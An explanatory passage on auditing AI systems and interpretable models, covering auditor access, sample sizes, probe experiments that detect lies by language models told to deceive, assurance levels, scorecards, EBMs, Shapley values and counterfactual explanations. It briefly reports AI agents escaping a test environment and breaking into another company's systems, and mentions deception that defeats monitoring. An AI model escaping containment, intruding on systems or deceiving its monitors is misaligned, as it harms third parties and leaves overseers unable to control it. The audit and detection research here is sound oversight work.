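Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. Their training methods are valuable to competitors, their data and logs contain personal information, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The law supports some of these concerns. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy act does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that EU data protection law requires the handling of personal data to be necessary and proportionate. Black-box access also carries risks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists ways people have used ordinary queries to infer a model's design, extract its training data or train a copy.

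Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The technical one is an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. In one variant, auditors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real one. The interface would also have to restrict access to some combinations of other values, because an auditor could use them to reconstruct the weights, and somebody would have to rule on disputed requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for mutually private evaluations on secure hardware, but only with small systems that were not in production.

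To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors can work at the company's site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards can come from financial auditing, and include confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement, rules on conflicts of interest, and penalties. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them.

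These measures could probably reduce the risk of leaks to a level that companies already accept. But they do nothing about another motive that Casper and colleagues mention, which is to avoid the legal liability that could follow if an audit exposed poor performance or careless risk management.

Outside investigators' access can remain narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

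### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor with excellent access can still have too few cases. Take the two districts with approval rates of 30% and 35%. By convention, auditors often accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of applicants needed from each district is then approximately

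$n = \dfrac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times 0.70+0.35\times 0.65)}{(0.35-0.30)^2} \approx 1{,}370$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The gap enters as a square, so small gaps are expensive to detect. For rates of 30% and 40%, about 350 applicants per district would be enough.

Even with 1,370 cases per district, an auditor could show only that some gap exists. If the standard allows a gap of three percentage points, the auditor has to show that a true gap of five points exceeds that limit. The difference is only two points, so detecting it takes 6.25 times as many cases, or roughly 8,600 per district.

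Groups are rarely of equal size. If only one applicant in ten comes from the district with the 30% rate, the auditor needs about 740 applicants from that district and 6,650 from the other to detect the original five-point gap. An auditor who compares twenty pairs of districts at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, even if the lender treats all the districts alike.

Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes equal treatment, whoever alleges a gap must prove it, which benefits a small lender. With 200 applicants from each district, an audit would detect the five-point gap only about 19% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of equal treatment. Reversing the presumption would require the lender to show that its gap is within the limit, which might be impossible for a lender with few customers. Someone has to choose between the risk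 of missing a real gap and the risk of failing a compliant lender, and that choice requires more than statistics.

An auditor who has black-box access but too few records can invent applicants and run them through the model. Cen and Alur warn that the audit's results can vary greatly depending on how the auditor invents the applicants.

### Access, data and compute in one experiment

Goyal and colleagues measured how well extra data or computing power can make up for less access. The auditor in their experiments was a small neural network called a probe. They trained it to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor may see of a model, using examples where they knew the truth, and then tested it on new cases. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, starting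 with the one closest to the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran every combination 64 times.

| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Weights in the probe (per layer of access) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Mean absolute error |
| Detect manipulated evidence | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | AUROC |
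| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | AUROC |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true value. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

**The fairness gap** is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs and pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, or four to ten percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone were enough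 for a fairly accurate estimate.

This is expected, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. But computing power may have mattered partly because of the design. The probe had to learn how to get the gap from raw inputs and summaries of the responses, whereas an auditor can subtract one approval rate from another. The finding that the number of queries matters is more dependable, and it agrees with the sample-size calculation.

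For manipulated evidence, access to the model's internals mattered most. The probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, when given only predictions, however much data or computing power was used. With access to all the hidden layers, it averaged about 0.69. This is a problem for any audit that relies on what the company chooses to report, including audits of historical records.

For lie detection, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model had judged simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They counted an answer as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.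 With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

More transcripts made up for much of the missing access to hidden layers, but not all of it. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the probe's score by about 0.17 without hidden layers and by about 0.06 with one. With no hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.98. Results differed a good deal between models. From the text of the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

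With full access and all the data, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where a model gives a wrong answer to someone who states a harmful purpose, its score was close to chance. More training data often made the probe worse at detecting other kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of the kind it trained on. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

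Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the exact trade-offs are unlikely to hold for a commercial system. The experiment still supports deciding on access, data and computing power together, based on the question being audited. For a lender's approval rates, 10,000 more records would be more useful than the weights. The weights become much more useful if the auditor has reason to doubt what the lender reports.

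### Assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They designed the levels for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

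| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, token probabilities, a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
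| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon after the proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. The outside investigation at OpenAI, which covered one incident and was not a full audit,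 fell short of even AAL-1 in its length and its access to the main model.

The higher levels partly guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. A company's flagship product may pass while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or staff may loosen a filter the week after the audit. In the lender's case, an auditor who examined only the loan model would have found nothing wrong with it on the day the document reader supplied net pay instead of gross.

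A small lender can't afford, and doesn't need, a $300,000 audit of a formula with three features. Its auditor could still adopt the most useful part of the scheme at almost no cost by listing in the report everything the auditor took on trust, starting with the assumption that the log contains every application.

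## Interpretable decision logic

An auditor can read the entire three-feature loan formula, so they do not have to take its logic on trust. Several other classes of model are interpretable in the same way, and some can express much more than a weighted sum.

### Scorecards, trees and rule lists

A point scorecard is a linear model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so that a clerk can add up the score by hand. The loan formula converts neatly if one point stands for 0.4 in $z$. An applicant then gets 1 point for every 10% of income spent on debt payments and 2 points for each missed payment, and loses 1 point for every four years in the job. The applicant with the 27% probability of default has $4 + 2 - 1 = 5$ points. Four points correspond to a probability of 19.8%, so the 20% threshold becomes a rule to refuse anyone with five points or more. Most formulas convert less neatly, and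 rounding can then reduce accuracy. Newer software avoids this loss by searching directly for the whole-number points that fit the data best.

A sparse decision tree asks only a few questions. CART, a standard method since 1984, picks the question that best separates the cases, does the same again within each branch, and finally prunes the result. It never checks whether a less promising first question would have led to a better tree. Newer methods search for the tree that minimises

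$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$

where a leaf is an end point of the tree. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that such searches now take seconds or minutes even on large datasets. Leo Breiman, the statistician who helped to develop CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin argues that the B belongs to CART and not to trees in general.

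A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides the case, so the reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. For example, if the third rule approves everyone with one missed payment, it applies only to applicants who matched neither of the first two.

### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount. Rudin points out that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which no straight line can represent. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a function:

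$\log\dfrac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$

The left side is the log-odds, the $z$ of the loan formula. $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ depends on one feature, so anyone can plot it as a curve. The last sum holds a few pairwise terms for features whose effects depend on each other, for example if a missed payment signals more risk in someone who has just changed jobs. Logistic regression is the special case where every $f_j$ is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

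The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, learns these functions from many tiny decision trees:

1. The software divides each feature's values into bins and starts from a constant prediction.
2. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using the first feature only, and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model.
3. It does the same with the second feature, then the third, and returns to the first after the last, often for thousands of rounds. The small steps make it less likely that one of two correlated features takes all the credit.
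4. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Since each tree used only that feature, the sum is a single curve, and the trees are no longer needed.
5. It estimates which pairs of features would reduce the remaining error most, and fits terms for the best few while leaving the curves unchanged.

In ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by the widely used programs XGBoost and LightGBM, each tree also corrects the errors of earlier ones. But each tree can combine many features, so the trees don't add up to one curve per feature. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that a person can read any one of these trees, but that the prediction comes from a great many trees interacting.

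Suppose a welfare agency uses an EBM to select claims for investigation, as Amsterdam did in a trial. The constant is −0.4. For one claim, recent changes in reported income add 0.5, missed appointments add 0.3, and a long stay at the same address subtracts 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The log-odds are 0.3, a probability of 0.574. The agency's threshold is 0.56, so the software flags the claim.

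| Term removed | Log-odds | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.574 | Flagged |
| Income changes (+0.5) | −0.2 | 0.450 | Not flagged |
| Missed appointments (+0.3) | 0.0 | 0.500 | Not flagged |
| Time at address (−0.1) | 0.4 | 0.599 | Flagged |

Removing either positive term reverses the decision. The threshold corresponds to log-odds of 0.241, so reducing either term by just 0.06 would also reverse it. A caseworker who checks only the largest term could therefore overlook an error in the missed-appointments term that, if corrected, would have cleared the claimant.

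The contributions are exact but easy to misread. EBM software centres each curve, so removing a term replaces the claimant's contribution with the average one. To see what would happen if she had missed no appointments, the caseworker has to instead look up the curve's value at zero, which may well be negative.

A curve can also be hard to interpret even when everyone can see it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms of EBMs are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against their knowledge of the subject. Koike restricted each pairwise term to a simple bell-like shape and, on six benchmarks, came close to the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes a related model built from rules, warns that readable rules may reflect bias or measurement errors. If the welfare agency calls some claimants in more often than others, those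 claimants have more appointments to miss, so the curve for missed appointments will partly reflect how often the agency calls people in.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a defendant denied bail and the judge who denied it both need to know the actual grounds for the risk score, because otherwise neither can find mistakes in them.

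The next premise is that an explanation constructed afterwards cannot reliably supply those grounds. The reason, given in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026), is that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, unless the model was needlessly complicated, in which case the simpler version could replace it. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is itself the explanation of the decision.

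People may still not understand the calculation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises Andrew Bell and colleagues' study of models for public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin's argument, but interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. An agency that chooses an EBM for its readability should probably test whether its caseworkers can use the curves.

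Rudin also claims that interpretable models have a practical benefit. From 2007, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from trouble tickets and cable records, some dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could read the logistic models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem, a benefit that comparing two methods on a fixed dataset does not measure.

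The last premise is that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy on most tabular data with noisy outcomes. Tabular data is arranged like a spreadsheet, and outcomes are noisy if they can differ between people with identical entries, as when only one of two such borrowers defaults. If all the premises hold, an opaque model adds risk for little or no gain in accuracy. The argument depends most on this last premise, because an opaque model that predicted defaults much better would give lenders a reason to accept its disadvantages.

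### How much accuracy is lost

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one:

$\{\, f : R(f) \le R(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$

Here $R$ is a model's expected error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in at most 21% belongs to the set.

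Rudin uses the set of about equally good models to explain why simple models do well. Noise makes complicated models perform worse on new data, so analysts have to use simpler ones, and a larger share of these are about equally good. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good models is likely to include some that a person can read. The argument depends on both noise and good approximation. Even when both hold, a readable model is only likely, so someone still has to look for one in each dataset.

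*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) compared several model classes by collecting every model whose error was within 5% of the best model's into one set. On reoffending data from the COMPAS dispute, the set included models from every class tested, including logistic models and optimised sparse trees. On two other datasets, about breast cancer and car evaluation, it included no sparse trees. Both problems are much less noisy than reoffending, so the pattern fits Rudin's theory, though three datasets are limited evidence.

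They also found that, among sparse trees that performed almost equally well on the COMPAS data, the importance of having no prior crimes ranged from zero to the highest of any feature. This is a drawback because reading one tree shows only how that tree classifies a defendant, and an equally accurate tree might have classified the same defendant on different grounds.

Rudin's favourite precedent comes from credit scoring. In 2001 Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires complex models, and he called this conflict with simplicity the Occam dilemma. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that he had not encountered it. His models with 27 to 36 features all performed the same on test data, and no adjustment for particular groups of customers improved on the overall scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.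 Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data. However, Hoadley's account is one practitioner's report on his employer's data, and a network with 2,000 weights is a weak baseline by present standards.

Benchmarks provide a broader test. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) has 1,000 points at its default settings. Elo ignores how narrow a win is, so the benchmark also reports "improvability". According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), this is how much lower the best method's error is than that of the method in question, averaged over datasets. Cheng, Gao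 and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed the leaderboard as it stood in autumn 2026, with 99 entries. These are some of them:

| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), default | 1,209 | 20.8% |
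| EBM, default | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | 988 | 33.8% |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as two of the most popular boosted-tree programs, though a third, CatBoost, does clearly better. Tuning widens the gap. LightGBM's lead of 156 points means it should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but the improvability figures imply that its error is typically only about 4% lower. "Combined" means that the software mixes several versions of a model, and a mix of EBMs is harder to interpret than a single EBM.

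The gap to the foundation models is larger. These are neural networks trained in advance on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. They take a lender's past cases as input and predict new ones without further training. The figures for Kumo-Tabular imply an error about 17% lower than that of the best EBM entry. For an EBM with an AUROC of 0.80, reducing the distance to a perfect 1 by 17% would raise the score to about 0.83. This is a rough conversion of averages, but a difference of that size would matter to most lenders.

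Rudin's claim that complex neural networks had not made progress on many noisy problems, and could not, is no longer tenable for tabular data as a whole. The narrower claim that readable models perform nearly as well as well-tuned boosted trees, and may match any model on very noisy data, can still be defended. TabArena can't confirm the part about noisy data because it doesn't sort its datasets by noise. It also leaves out data in which time matters, so its results may not carry over to a lender predicting next year's defaults from the last few years' loans. BeyondArena, a newer suite, includes such data, but none of the 41 methods it tested was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of readable model. A lender therefore has to fit both kinds of model to its own records, test them on its most recent loans, and work out how much money the difference in performance is worth.

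Foundation models may also become easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Accuracy on 55 datasets matched that of existing foundation models. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most toward an applicant's score. But nobody can read how the network determines which borrowers are similar.

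### Images, text and concept bottlenecks

Rudin does not extend her claim about accuracy to images and language. A photograph's contents determine whether it should be labelled "chair", so there is little noise to produce a large set of equally good models. Pixels are also poor inputs for an additive model. The same brightness in one pixel may belong to a chair in one photograph and to the floor in another, so a curve for each pixel would predict almost nothing. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that additive models perform worse when outcomes depend on many features acting together.

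A concept bottleneck model makes only the later part of its calculation readable. For a chest scan, a neural network first turns the pixels into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "fluid in the lung". A simple formula, often a weighted sum, then turns those scores into a diagnosis. Developers train the model to get both the concepts and the diagnosis right, so they need training examples labeled with both. A doctor who sees that the score for fluid is wrong can correct it and recompute the diagnosis, but can't see how the network got from the pixels to that score.

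A concept's score may also include information that its name doesn't indicate, a fault known as leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. In a hiring model, the arithmetic would correctly show how much "sports" added to a candidate's score, but the reader would have no sign that part of that amount came from gender.

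They work at the company Guide Labs, where they applied the bottleneck to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers $h$, from which the last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Before that layer, the concept module splits $h$ into three parts:

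$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of contributions from named concepts, which come from a library of more than 33,000. The second, $\hat{u}$, comes from concepts that the model forms in training and nobody has named, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. The last layer is linear, so the score of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$\text{score}(y) = W_y\cdot\hat{k} \;+\; W_y\cdot\hat{u} \;+\; W_y\cdot\varepsilon$

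where $W_y$ holds the last layer's weights for that token. Suppose the model writes the lender's summary and calls an applicant's income "irregular". The loan officer could learn that the concept "seasonal work" added 1.8 to that word's score and "self-employment" added 0.9 (invented numbers again).

The split is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They randomly drop the residual during training to discourage the model from depending on it. The unnamed concepts, which far outnumber the named ones, are a separate gap, because a person learns very little from reading that concept 48,211 raised a word's score. A high share for "concepts" is therefore reassuring only if it excludes the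 unnamed ones.

Software generated the concept names, and they did fairly well in a test where people rated how well different names fitted the words characteristic of a concept. On a scale of 1 to 5, the generated names averaged 3.98, names that other people had written 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. The test covered only a sample of the library. Madsen and colleagues also do not claim that a person can understand the entire model. Billions of unreadable weights still determine which concepts are active, so only the last step is interpretable.

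The concept module appears to reduce performance only modestly. In experiments that compared models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power, the reduction was small and did not grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, which came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which also raises scores, so the 10% gap does not isolate the module's effect. The experiments are better evidence of that effect, though they did not test models close to the scale of the largest commercial ones.

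### Hybrid models and unequal access to readable decisions

A hybrid model uses readable rules for the cases they handle well and sends the rest to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce one trained on the COMPAS data:

- If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
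- Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, use a random forest.

A 35-year-old defendant with two prior crimes can read the rule that was applied and contest its use if one of the crimes was wrongly attributed to them. No rule covers defendants under 24, so all of them receive the random forest's prediction.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality as the largest difference between groups in the share of people the rules cover. If the rules cover 70% of one group and 40% of another, the inequality is 0.30. They trained thousands of hybrid models with each of four methods, using the COMPAS data and two larger datasets about income and employment. They compared groups by age, gender and race. The inequality was usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In some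 models it came close to 1, because the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost everyone in another was sent to the forest. With one method on the COMPAS data, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.

A decision can be readable and still unfavourable, as the second rule in the example shows. Equal coverage gives people an equal chance to check the reasons for a decision, but the error rates for each group need a separate test.

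Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the disparity by modifying two of the four methods, which search systematically through possible rule lists. They made these methods reject any list whose disparity in the training data exceeded 0.05. Disparities on new cases fell substantially, accuracy barely changed, and the lists needed at most a few more rules. In many settings the predictions themselves also became more equal between groups. This is another use of the Rashomon set, since some of the many models with similar accuracy distributed the readable decisions more evenly.

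The cap did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. When the rules covered about half of all cases, many people fell under a readable rule in some of the near-equal models and under the forest in others. Whether such a person gets reasons she can check depends on which of these models the developer happened to pick.

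## Explanations produced after the decision

A defendant under 24 whom the hybrid model sends to its random forest can get only a post-hoc explanation. Such explanations can answer three questions. A refused loan applicant may ask which facts influenced her score, or what would have to change for her to get the loan. An auditor is more likely to ask how the model treats applicants in general. A correct answer to one of these questions can be a wrong answer to another, and confusing them causes much of the trouble with explanations.

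Explanations of how an opaque model treats applicants in general often come from a surrogate, a readable model such as a small decision tree fitted to the opaque model's outputs instead of to real outcomes. Suppose the tree agrees with a lender's neural network on 95% of 10,000 applicants. If most of the 500 disagreements are among the lender's 600 self-employed applicants, the tree misrepresents how the network treats that group. An auditor who relies on a surrogate should therefore measure its agreement with the original model separately for each group that matters.

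### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the output. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The method adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. The value for feature $i$ out of $n$ is

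$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ holds the ones added before $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest take values from a baseline, usually the training data. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

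In the three-feature loan formula each feature adds to $z$ separately, so the order makes no difference. A feature's Shapley value is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the baseline average. Here are the values for the applicant with the 27% probability of default, against two baselines (the averages are invented):

| Feature | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shapley value | Average of those who just passed | Shapley value |
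|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 40% | 28% | +0.48 | 35% | +0.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.6 | +0.32 | 0.3 | +0.56 |
| Years in job | 4 | 6 | +0.20 | 2 | −0.20 |

In one comparison, the applicant's debt is the main reason for the refusal, and her four years in the job count against her. In the other, her missed payment is the main reason, and her four years in the job count in her favor. All six numbers are correct. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the official commentary on US credit rules suggests both comparisons as ways to choose the reasons a lender gives.

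Reasons can also change when the lender retrains its model. Li trained several models on 10,000 credit scores simulated from a known formula. In the formula, the share of available credit in use had a Shapley value of 25 and late payments had 24. One accurate neural network reversed the order, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. The two features were nearly tied in the formula, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that the problem is general when features are correlated. If one good model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on rent, no single ranking can be faithful to both.

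### Equal attributions, different behaviour

Two hypothetical models each use two features. One outputs 1 only when both features are present, and the other outputs 1 when either is.

| Features present | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, and another outputs 1 when either is present. For a case with both features, measured against a baseline with neither, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. This is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second, which is 0 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 0 in the second. Yet removing one feature changes the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. If the features were a missed payment and a recent job change, and an output of 1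 meant refusal, an applicant who learned that each contributed half would not know whether correcting one of them would get her the loan.

Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Suppose a model predicts default from the number of credit cards alone, giving a risk of 25% with no cards, 20% with one and 10% with three. The average prediction is 12%, so an applicant with one card gets an attribution of +8 percentage points for it. She might conclude that having fewer cards would lower her predicted risk, but cancelling the card would raise it to 25%.

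Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures are unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

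Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near a case, for example whether the risk rises or falls as a feature increases. For any rule they might follow,

$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

where specificity is the chance of recognising one behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing. The proof works by building models. Near the case, the model can behave in any chosen way. Further away, where the baseline lies, one can bend it until the attribution equals any chosen number. A model in which risk rises and one in which it falls can therefore have identical attributions.

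The theorem applies to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, but not to linear ones. It also concerns the worst case, which typical models might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

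They propose changing the input and rerunning the model many times. In their example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time without false alarms. That is a lot of runs for a large language model but trivial for a loan model. An auditor who only wants to know what happens when one applicant's income rises needs only a few.

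### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have had to be different for the model to reach another decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. The explanation lists some variables with their actual values, gives other values for them, and reports the score the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it changes as little as possible. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation without understanding the model's internals.

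For the applicant with the 27% probability of default and the 20% threshold, all of these are true:

- With debt payments at 30% of income instead of 40%, she would have had the loan.
- With eight years in her job instead of four, she would have had the loan.
- With debt payments at 35% and six years in her job, she would have had the loan.
- Without the missed payment, she would have had the loan.

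The smallest change depends on how many years in a job are treated as equivalent to ten percentage points of debt, and Barocas and colleagues argue that the distribution of the training data cannot determine that equivalence. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous. Each item on the applicant's list is sufficient, but none is necessary. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. But each one reveals more of the model, and a lender that gives only one can choose whichever suits its own interests.

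A change in a feature also differs from an action a person can take. Suppose the applicant pays 1,200 a month on debts out of an income of 3,000. She follows the advice to reduce her debt share to 30% by finding a job that pays 4,000. Her years in the job drop to zero, and her probability of default is again exactly 27%. Barocas and colleagues use the same pair of features to show that an explanation that holds everything else constant can fail in practice. She might do better to wait. The formula counts missed payments for only two years, so after that, with the same debt share and no new missed payments, her probability of default would be 12%. Software that treats the past as unchangeable would never suggest waiting. All the advice assumes that the lender will still be using the same model and threshold when she reapplies.

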